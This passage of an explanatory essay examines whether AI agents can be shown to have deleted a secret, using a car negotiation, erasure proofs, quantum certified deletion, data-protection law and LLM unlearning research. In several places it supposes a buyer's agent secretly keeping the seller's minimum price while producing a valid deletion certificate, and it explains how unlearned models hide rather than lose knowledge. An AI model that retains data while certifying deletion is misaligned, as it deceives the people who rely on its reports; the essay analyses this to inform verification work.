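A device with a radio could keep its old data by passing the random data to a helper and sending back whatever the helper computes. Perito and Tsudik suggest that the checker jam the device's communication with everyone else. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal on some radio bands. Trujillo-Rasua also proves that, under standard assumptions about attackers, no erasure test is secure if the helper can be anywhere, so the checker has to keep the helper at some minimum distance.

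It can do this by timing the replies, a technique called distance bounding. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within time $t$ must come from a distance of at most

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within one microsecond must come from less than about 150 metres away.

Bursuc and colleagues use this in a two-stage test. The device first fills its memory, with no strict time limit. The checker then asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data, one at a time, and each must arrive too soon for a distant helper to have supplied it. If a fraction $f$ of the blocks is missing, the device passes $r$ rounds with probability about $(1-f)^r$. With 71 rounds, a device missing 10% of the blocks passes less than 0.1% of the time.

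This works much less well for something as small as a price. Suppose the device has 8 kilobytes of memory, divided into 256 blocks of 32 bytes. If it used one block to store the price, it would still pass 71 rounds about 76% of the time. The checker would need about 1,765 rounds to reduce that chance to 0.1%.

To avoid sending so much data, the checker can send a short random seed, from which the device computes the data that will fill its memory. A dishonest device might keep only the seed and compute each block when the checker asks for it. To prevent this, Bursuc and colleagues make each block a hash of earlier blocks, in a pattern that forces a device with too many missing blocks to compute a long chain of hashes and miss the time limit.

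### How long the tests take

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, compared seven of these methods on three low-cost microcontrollers. A laptop about a metre away acted as the checker and communicated with them by Bluetooth. The researchers tried up to six hash functions with each method. These are the best times for five of the methods, in seconds:

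| Method | Memory erased | Resists a distant helper | F5529 chip, 2 KB | FR5994 chip, 2 KB | CC2652 chip, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data with a checksum (2010) | All | No | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Short seed (2011) | All | No | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Short seed (2014) | At least 1/32 | No | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Random data with timed replies (2024) | 90% | Yes | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Short seed with timed replies (2024) | 90% | Yes | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

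No method was best on all three chips. Sending random data was quick on the first two, which used a simple Bluetooth module. It was slow on the third, which has a faster processor but a more complex version of Bluetooth that delayed every message. The 2011 method takes time proportional to the square of the memory size, but it did well because the memory was so small.

These tests measured speed, and the researchers erased only a fixed area of less than 2% of each chip's memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that a real deployment would need different software. It would probably also need a different radio. On the third chip, the 71 timed rounds of the last method took about 6.6 seconds, or 93 milliseconds each. In 93 milliseconds, a radio signal could travel to a helper nearly 14,000 kilometres away and back. The timing would therefore rule out hardly any helpers unless the checker knew almost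 exactly how much of the delay was unavoidable.

### Why the test fails for an agent in the cloud

An agent that runs on cloud servers has no fixed memory for the checker to fill. Its company can rent more storage at any time, and the checker doesn't know how much the company already has. A helper machine could also be in the next rack. To exclude a helper ten metres away, the checker would have to stand beside the server and detect a delay of 67 nanoseconds.

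Filling the server's memory would also erase the agent, its language model and any other customers' data. The company would then have to reload them from another machine, which could also have stored the price.

Even for an isolated device, the test shows only what is in its memory at the time. A sensor can pass the test after sending its readings to the company.

A checker who wanted to isolate a whole data centre would need far more equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every wire that carries information between an AI data centre and the outside world, to help verify international agreements. The taps would hash all the traffic, so an auditor could later demand the matching data and have it checked. A gateway device would remove hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of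 the traffic. Governments might agree to this, but a private car seller couldn't ask for it. The taps also wouldn't detect a copy moved between two machines inside the data centre, because it would never cross a tapped wire.

### Two measurements that exclude each other

Quantum deletion uses particles, such as photons, that can carry a bit in either of two ways, each with its own measurement. The matching measurement reveals the bit, while the other gives 0 or 1 at random and destroys the bit. Broadbent and Islam store a message in one way and the evidence of deletion in the other, and the recipient doesn't know which particles are which.

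Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, give a simpler version of the scheme, and Cheng and Guo (2025), in *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion*, illustrate it with eight particles. Suppose the seller's agent wants to send one secret bit, which is 1 if the seller would accept less than $12,500. It prepares these particles:

| Particle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
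|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Message | Message | Check | Check | Check | Message | Message | Check |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result of the reading measurement | 1 | 0 | Random | Random | Random | 1 | 1 | Random |
| Result of the deleting measurement | Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | Random | Random | 1 |

The message particles contain three 1s. Because three is odd, the seller's agent flips the secret bit from 1 to 0. (If the number were even, the agent would leave the bit unchanged.) The agent then sends the particles with an encrypted note that contains the flipped bit and identifies which particles are which.

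The buyer's agent can now do one of two things:

- To read the secret, it gets the key from the seller's agent and decrypts the note. It applies the reading measurement to the message particles, counts the 1s, and flips the bit back.
- To delete the secret, it applies the deleting measurement to all eight particles and returns the results. The seller's agent looks only at the check particles, which should give 0, 0, 1 and 1. The message bits are gone, so the buyer's agent can't recover the secret even if it gets the key later.

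A dishonest buyer's agent might apply the reading measurement to every particle and save the results in case it gets the key later. It would then have to guess the check bits. Each guess is right half the time, so the agent passes a check on $m$ particles with probability $2^{-m}$. That is one in 16 for the four check particles here, and about one in a trillion for 40.

It could also try a measurement halfway between the two, which gives the right bit about 85% of the time for either kind of particle. With the eight particles above, it would pass the check 53% of the time and, after getting the key, work out the secret correctly 62.5% of the time. With 40 particles of each kind, it would pass only 0.2% of the time and do no better than a coin toss at finding the secret, which depends on all 40 message bits. Broadbent and Islam prove that, whatever its strategy, a holder that is likely to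 pass the check must have little chance of recovering the message bits.

*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first laboratory demonstration, which used single photons. Even the correct measurement gave the wrong bit 0.96% of the time, so a real checker has to allow some mistakes. The method tolerates error rates of up to 11%. If the checker examined 100 photons and allowed 11 mistakes, a holder who had applied the reading measurement to all of them would typically get about 50 wrong, and would pass less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

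The experiment had no quantum memory, a device that can store a quantum state and release it on demand. The recipient therefore had to choose between reading and deleting as each photon arrived, rather than storing the message and deciding later. Hufnagel and colleagues suggest a use that doesn't require such storage. A company could send a software licence repeatedly, and the customer would prove each time that it had deleted it, until it wanted to use the licence.

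### More kinds of encryption, and customers with ordinary computers

Broadbent and Islam's scheme requires the two parties to share a secret key, which they can use only once. Bartusek and Khurana extended certified deletion to many other kinds of encryption by using each kind to encrypt the note that accompanies the particles. These include public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can read it, and attribute-based encryption, in which a person's attributes, such as their job, determine whether they can read it. Once the holder has produced a valid certificate, even unlimited computing power can't recover the message.

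These systems usually rely on a central authority that issues everyone's keys and could misuse them. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal, 2026) removes this authority by letting users generate their own keys. In some of its schemes, anyone can check the deletion certificate.

All of these schemes require the sender to prepare and transmit quantum states. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, September 2026) describes a general method for a customer with only an ordinary computer and internet connection, though the server still needs a quantum computer. The method uses a mathematical function that gives the same output for two different inputs. Finding both inputs is too hard without a secret called a trapdoor, which the customer has.

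1. The server prepares a quantum state that combines the two inputs, and proves to the customer that it has done so correctly.
2. Further messages between them add a hidden bit to the state. The bit determines how the two inputs combine, and the customer can calculate it with the trapdoor.
3. The customer uses this bit to mask the message, then encrypts the result and sends it to the server.
4. To delete the message, the server measures the state and obtains one of the two inputs. This destroys the hidden bit. Anyone can check the certificate by putting that input into the function and comparing the output with the one the server gave at the start.

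The customer can also check that the message hasn't been stolen without destroying it, or can retrieve it and delete it from the server at the same time. But Kalai and Raizes think this approach is unlikely to protect against unlimited computing power. The ordinary messages that set up the quantum state also determine what it contains, and nobody can prove that the server has deleted its record of them. The method is therefore secure only if a mathematical problem called learning with errors remains too hard even for quantum computers.

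Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs only hardware that can prepare and measure one particle at a time, plus a quantum memory if the recipient wants to decide later whether to delete. Kalai and Raizes' scheme needs much more capable hardware, because its server has to compute the function on many inputs at once and preserve the result until the customer wants it deleted.

### Reading first and deleting afterwards

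A deletion certificate means little if the holder had the key before producing it. In the example with eight particles, a buyer's agent with the key knows that particles 1, 2, 6 and 7 carry the message. It can apply the reading measurement to those four and learn the secret without touching the check particles. Later, it can apply the deleting measurement to the check particles (3, 4, 5 and 8), make up results for the other four, and pass the check every time.

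Murshid and colleagues explain why a better design can't fix this. If decryption almost always gives the correct message, the result is nearly certain in advance, and measuring a nearly certain result hardly disturbs a quantum state. The holder can therefore read the message and still produce a valid certificate.

Cheng and Guo avoid this by making decryption unreliable. In their scheme, the holder has the key from the start but must guess which of two measurements to use, so it can read the message only half the time. If it measures the particles one by one, it destroys $e$ check particles, and its chance of then producing a valid certificate is less than $2^{-e}$. A dishonest holder can do better by measuring all the particles together, and Cheng and Guo calculate that the sender would detect this only half the time.

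Certified deletion is therefore most useful for information that someone has to store but may never need to read. Broadbent and Islam give the example of a loan. The borrower sends the lender an encrypted cheque for the full amount plus 15% interest, and arranges for the lender to receive the key on the due date. If the lender wants the money back early, it first proves that it has deleted the cheque, so it can't also collect the interest.

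Bartusek and Khurana's version for fully homomorphic encryption would in principle let a negotiating agent use the information without reading it. The buyer's server could compare its budget with the encrypted minimum, return an encrypted answer, reverse the computation and then certify deletion. The guarantee assumes the server behaves honestly during the computation. If a language model ran the negotiation, including this comparison, the server would also have to run that model on encrypted data inside a quantum computer, which is far beyond any existing machine.

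Today's language models read ordinary text. Even if the seller's agent had encoded its minimum price in photons, the buyer's agent would have had to convert it to ordinary bits before its model could use it. The buyer's agent could then have saved the $12,000 figure in its notes and still produced a valid certificate of erasure for the photons.

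## The view that law and penalties must do the work

Sealed hardware and quantum encryption help only if both sides adopt them before anyone discloses a secret. People can still turn to the law afterwards, as they have long done where they can't verify forgetting. For example, an engineer who moves to a competitor still remembers the old employer's designs. The old employer has a contract that forbids the engineer from using them, and it sues if it discovers a breach, rather than testing the engineer's memory.

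Supporters of this view would treat AI agents the same way. A legal duty to delete covers every copy the holder has, including those the checker doesn't know about, and it binds the people who run the agent. The threat of a large fine may also deter dishonest holders, who can defeat most technical checks.

### The right to erasure

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, gives people the right to have an organisation delete their personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or the person may have withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. There are five exceptions, including freedom of expression, a legal duty to keep the data, and the need for it in a legal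 claim.

The private seller's $12,000 minimum probably counts as personal data because it is information about an identifiable person, though a dealership's minimum usually wouldn't. After the talks failed, the seller could argue that the buyer's company no longer needed the figure, and the company might reply that it needed the transcript in case of a dispute.

The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, recommends in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Some organisations use software that automatically records each deletion. Like the deletion receipts in agents' memory systems, these records don't show whether somebody copied the data before it was deleted.

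The same report describes a coordinated check in 2025, in which 32 regulators contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 responses. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as "average", and half had concerns about backups, which many organisations left out by default when they handled erasure requests. One organisation thought personal data in emails was exempt. Others let customers delete an account but kept the data in internal systems, or masked part of a record and treated the rest as anonymous.

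A questionnaire can reveal mistakes like these, which careless organisations make, but it is much less likely to expose a dishonest organisation. For 23 of the 32 regulators, this was a fact-finding exercise, and the EDPB suggests that fear of an investigation may have kept some organisations from answering.

Formal enforcement often starts with a complaint, typically from someone whose request an organisation has refused or delayed. Someone who receives confirmation that their data was deleted has no reason to complain, even if the organisation kept all of it.

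### Personal data inside trained models

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) recall the case that established the right to be forgotten, which Mario Costeja González won in 2014. It made Google remove search results linking to outdated information about his financial difficulties. A search engine can remove a link fairly easily, but a neural network has no separate entry to remove. Aslam and colleagues warn that approximate unlearning offers no verifiable assurance and may fall short of strict legal requirements.

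The EDPB accepts in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. It treats a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting anyone's training data from the weights or obtaining it by questioning the model. The assessment must consider every method the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

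The company has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, such as design documents, risk assessments and the results of attacks it has tried on its own model. If the regulator isn't satisfied, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, without having to extract anyone's data. The EDPB adds that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test.

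This standard is less demanding than comparison with a counterpart that never saw the transcript. A model could learn from the seller's transcript how to bargain for used cars, and the regulators could still accept it as anonymous if it revealed nothing about the seller.

If a company trained its model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to delete that data. If deleting only that data isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole training dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

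### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already ordered a company to destroy models. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete every model it had developed, even partly, with its users' facial images and other biometric data.

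As evidence, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement about each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to file a compliance report after a year and keep records showing that it had obeyed the order. The FTC could demand further records, interview employees who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. The order didn't require anyone to search the company's computers or test its products for traces of the deleted data.

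A sworn statement can still deter lying, because anyone who signs a false one personally risks prosecution. The power to pose as customers could also help, because investigators could then run the marker test of Sommer and colleagues on photos they had uploaded.

The Harvard JOLT Digest contrasts the Everalbum order with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but neither had to give up its algorithms. Everalbum paid no fine because the FTC couldn't seek one for a first offence, according to Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*.

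Data misuse cases can also take many years to settle. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The FTC began investigating after a 2019 newspaper article and announced a settlement with OkCupid, with no fine, in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai, which the FTC didn't accuse of wrongdoing, then certified that it had deleted the photos and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. It didn't say how long it had used those models, and models derived from them may still exist elsewhere.

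### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can force a company to break an honest promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so the newspaper could look for evidence of copying. OpenAI argued in a formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and disregarded their choices.

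OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement that the judge approved in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to continue saving the output of certain accounts.

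Users could not have found out by questioning ChatGPT that OpenAI still had their deleted conversations. The Everalbum order handles this problem better. It let the company keep data that a court required as evidence, but the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then confirm the deletion once the requirement ended. AI companies could promise their users the same disclosure and confirmation.

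### Who can inspect what providers keep

The retention periods in AI companies' terms range from 24 hours for Google's cache to two years for sessions that Anthropic flags for a violation. An outsider can't easily check whether the companies follow them. The caches, abuse-monitoring logs and flagged sessions are on systems the companies control, so an auditor would need the company's permission or a legal power to compel access, and even then couldn't rule out a copy elsewhere.

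Without the AI company's help, an auditor working for a customer can examine Claude Code's transcripts, which are on the user's own machine, and content that OpenAI's newer safety system leaves on the customer's infrastructure.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose that keeping the data is worth $G$ to a company, that the chance of detection is $p$, and that getting caught would cost $C$. A company that cares only about money will delete the data if

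$$pC > G,$$

which is the same reasoning that limited how valuable a secret hardware providers could protect.

In the car sale, suppose the two agents would otherwise settle on $13,500, halfway between the asking price and the seller's minimum. Knowing the minimum could then save the buyer $1,500. The penalty needed to cancel that gain rises quickly as detection becomes less likely.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
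|---|---|
| 50% | $3,000 |
| 10% | $15,000 |
| 1% | $150,000 |
| 0.1% | $1.5 million |

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is large enough for any of these cases. Actual fines can be far smaller. The EDPB reports that a Finnish parking company had to pay €70,000, partly for keeping data too long, and that the Dutch regulator fined another company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected cost of a €70,000 fine is €700, though regulators might punish deliberate concealment more heavily.

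The deterrent effect of destroying a model depends on how much the company loses. If it loses only what it gained from the data, then $C = G$, and the expected loss $pC$ is less than the gain $G$ unless detection is certain. But the Everalbum order covered even models developed only partly with the users' data. Suppose such data adds $1 million to the value of a model worth $100 million. The threat of losing the whole model would then deter the company if the chance of detection were above 1%. This works only if the model is still valuable when the order arrives, and few models would still be valuable after a delay as long as OkCupid's.

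Delay weakens fines as well. To a company that discounts future costs by 8% a year, a $1 million fine due in twelve years is equivalent to about $400,000 today.

Large-scale retention is easier to deter than a single hidden note. Suppose the buyer's company keeps the minimums of 1,000 sellers, gains $1,500 from each, and runs an independent 0.1% risk of detection each time. The chance that at least one case exposes the practice is

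$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The total gain is $1.5 million, so a single penalty of about $2.4 million would be enough to cancel it out. For one seller, a 0.1% risk would require a penalty of $1.5 million to cancel out a gain of $1,500.

### How hidden copies come to light

The chance of detection is the weakest part of this argument. People seldom discover secret retention, and nobody knows how often they miss it, because a regulator that finds no hidden copies can't tell whether companies are honest or good at hiding them.

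Supporters of legal penalties reply that a hidden copy can be discovered without testing the agent, for example when an employee reports it. If 20 employees know about the copy and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within three years is $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45%. If only one person knows, it is about 3%. Agents that manage their own storage could make whistleblowing less likely, because a company may need fewer people to maintain a hidden copy.

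Journalists can also expose misuse, as they did with OkCupid. So can lawsuits, since courts can make companies produce documents and employees testify. In July 2026, the Times and other news outlets asked a judge to sanction OpenAI (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

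According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the news outlets also say that an OpenAI engineer's testimony in April revealed a store of about 78 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which the company had collected before the lawsuit began. They accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of outputs after the lawsuit began, in breach of its duty to preserve them. If the first allegation is true, it took more than two years of litigation to reveal the store, even though the court could compel testimony. The copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

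The seller's agent can't expect much help from the law or its penalties. A lawsuit over $1,500 would probably cost more than it recovered, and perhaps only one person at the buyer's company knows about the note. Penalties are more likely to deter a company that keeps many people's data for years, because more of its employees might talk and some of the people affected can afford to sue.

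## Does a model that stops answering still hold the knowledge?

Suppose the buyer's company trained a model on the car negotiation and then tried to make the model unlearn it. The model now gives a wrong figure for the seller's minimum. It may have lost the correct figure, or it may still hold that figure in its weights and have learned not to produce it. In the second case, a minor change to the weights could bring the correct figure back, and companies routinely make such changes before release.

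Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Now imagine a world in which the other year is correct, and a company there trains a model and unlearns the date in the same way. If unlearning removes the date, nobody can tell from the final weights which world the model came from. In symbols,

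$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can visit the other world, so researchers look for indirect evidence.

### How unlearning methods work

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) sorts twelve unlearning methods into three families. The first makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, the second disrupts how the model processes that text internally, and the third trains the model to refuse.

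The simplest method in the first family is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises the loss instead. If the model gives an answer a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11, and pushing the probability down to 1% raises it to 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so this can go on until the model is useless. Most versions therefore add a second goal:

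$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Training lowers $L$, which raises the model's loss on text it should forget and lowers its loss on text it should keep. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two effects.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the damage differently. It comes from preference training, in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer to each question. NPO uses only the worse ones, which here are the answers to forget. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives to such an answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO lowers

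$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant. At first $r$ is 1, and NPO pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the push falls to 18% of that strength once each word of a 20-word answer has become about three times less likely. NPO thus eases off as the model stops giving the answer, whether or not the knowledge has gone.

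Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) belongs to the second family. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU trains some layers to produce disturbed activations for text on the unwanted topic and normal ones for everything else. Refusal training, in the third family, trains the model to answer each unwanted question with a reply such as "I do not know the answer."

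All of these methods reward a change in what the model produces or in how it processes certain text. A model can meet that objective by hiding a fact, which may take a much smaller change to the weights than removing it.

### How researchers score unlearning

Retraining a modern language model from scratch to get a version that never saw the information to be forgotten is computationally infeasible, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Three benchmarks from 2024 became the usual substitutes.

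- TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model about all of them, then make it forget some. Since the teaching is brief, they can also produce a counterpart that never learned about those authors. The score depends on how closely the two models match in the probabilities they give to right and wrong answers.
- MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Its six criteria include whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content.
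- WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *K-Bench* that a model can do well on the TOFU benchmark just by refusing to answer. Pal found that multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP often overstates the success of unlearning because it ignores what the model writes when it answers freely. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another.

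### Asking in a different way

The easiest follow-up is to reword the question. Deeb and Roger describe an earlier experiment in which researchers recovered information from a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books. One of several methods that worked was changing the format of the questions. Changing the language can work too. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, so a company that tested its model only in English could miss information that questions in Turkish would recover.

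The format of the answer matters as much as the format of the question. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, looked for short additions to WMDP questions that would make a model give the right answer. They succeeded much less often with a model unlearned by NPO than with the original when the answer was a letter, but tended to succeed more often with the unlearned model when the models had to write the answer out. A tester who used only one format would have been wrong about the other.

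Prompts can also mislead in the opposite direction, by supplying the knowledge they seem to reveal. In one earlier attack, researchers used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's score on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information the string could carry. Each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the whole string could hold

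$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

while the correct answers to 55% of the questions amount to about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits. In principle, then, the string had room for all the answers the model got right.

To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to memorise the test. They then searched for a string that worked well on the copy and gave that string to the original, which hadn't memorised the test. The original's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

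### Retraining on other facts

A stronger test is to train the unlearned model a little further and check whether the lost knowledge returns. In a case cited by Feng and colleagues, a model scored 64.4% on the biology questions in WMDP before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% afterwards, slightly better than guessing. Other researchers then trained it on five examples from the material it was meant to keep, and its score rose to 62.4%.

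Five examples can't teach a model much biology, but longer retraining might. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so knew nothing about its invented authors. After training on questions about some of the authors, the model did significantly better on questions about the others. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, a tester might wrongly conclude that it had kept the knowledge.

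Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They made Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, unlearn 785 facts.
2. They retrained it on 628 of those facts.
3. They tested it on the other 157, which the retraining hadn't mentioned.
4. They divided its score by that of the original model after the same retraining, and called the result the recovery rate.

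For facts the model learned in its main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested, including RMU and gradient ascent combined with training on retained text. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the *retained* material to 25%, retraining brought back much of the forgotten material.

The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught these to the model in a short extra round of training, and then tried to make the model unlearn them. RMU again did badly, but the recovery rate for two other methods was below 35%. That is close to what removal would look like, since guessing among four options gets about a quarter of the answers right, and a model that had never seen the birth years scored as high as 31.2% after the same retraining.

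Deeb and Roger suspect that recent training leaves a shallower mark that is easier to undo, though they tested only one set of recently learned facts. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model new facts and then remove them, will make unlearning look more reliable than it is for older knowledge. This would help the private seller, because a company that trains on its negotiation transcripts would normally do so in a late, short round of training.

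### Rounding the weights

Companies often compress a model before release by rounding its weights, a process known as quantization. With $N$ bits per weight, the gap between neighbouring values in a simple scheme is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group. If that is 200, the gap is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives.

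Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether rounding a model's weights can also undo the forgetting. The table shows how closely the models could recite the Harry Potter novels, with 100 being a perfect match. To protect the model's other abilities, the researchers combined each unlearning method with either further training on text it was not meant to forget or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that text.

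| Model | Before rounding | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | Not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

In tests on news and books, models unlearned with these safeguards kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before their weights were rounded to 4 bits and 83% afterward. Without a safeguard, gradient ascent left nothing to recover, but the model also scored zero on everything it was meant to keep.

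This is better evidence than most retraining tests provide, because rounding adds no information about Harry Potter. The retrained model's score hardly changed, which confirms this, so the passages that came back must have been in the weights throughout.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes rounding a model's weights to 4 bits as the standard last step before release, but researchers usually test forgetting before that step. A company could therefore honestly report that its model had forgotten a text, then release a rounded version that recites it.

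Zhang and colleagues blamed how small unlearning's changes are, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Forgetting That Sticks* puts a typical change at about 0.000001 and the gap between 4-bit values at about 0.00084, which is 840 times larger. But rounding needn't erase small changes, because some weights lie so close to the boundary between two rounded values that a tiny change carries them across. If the weights are evenly spread, about one in 840 will cross, and each of these moves by a whole gap. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is more than nine million, enough in principle to preserve the overall effect.

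Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace the failure to the unlearning software instead. Five of the seven public code collections they examined, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, store weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, when training on a single graphics chip. Near 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0005 apart. A typical unlearning step of 0.00001 is less than half that gap, so the software rounds the weight back to its old value every time. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the same step does change the weight.

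As a result, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed in the two most widely used programs. The unlearning was concentrated in weights very close to zero, and some 4-bit formats can barely represent the differences between such values.

Yuan and Yuan fixed this by making the software round up or down at random, with the odds set so that small steps add up correctly on average, and changed nothing else. For Llama-2-7B and the news articles, the recitation score after 4-bit rounding fell from 30.2 to 0.09. Both models had trained for a long time, and the corrected one had gone well past the point where it resembled a model that never saw the articles, so Yuan and Yuan repeated the comparison with models they had stopped training earlier. In these models, 4-bit rounding raised the recitation score by 24.9 points with the faulty software and by 2.1 points with the corrected software.

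The 2024 models still contained the text, but rounding doesn't necessarily undo unlearning if the software works properly. Passing the rounding test doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because knowledge could stay hidden in a model even after rounding.

Yu and colleagues trained secrets into models, then tried to remove them with twenty published methods that change a model's weights. None demonstrably removed the secrets. Some models still gave the secret when asked, some became unusable as agents, and others didn't match a model retrained without the secret. A method based on refusal resisted every attempt at extraction, but there was no evidence that the knowledge was gone. The best-scoring method varied from model to model, so a company can't just pick the top method in a published ranking.

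### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

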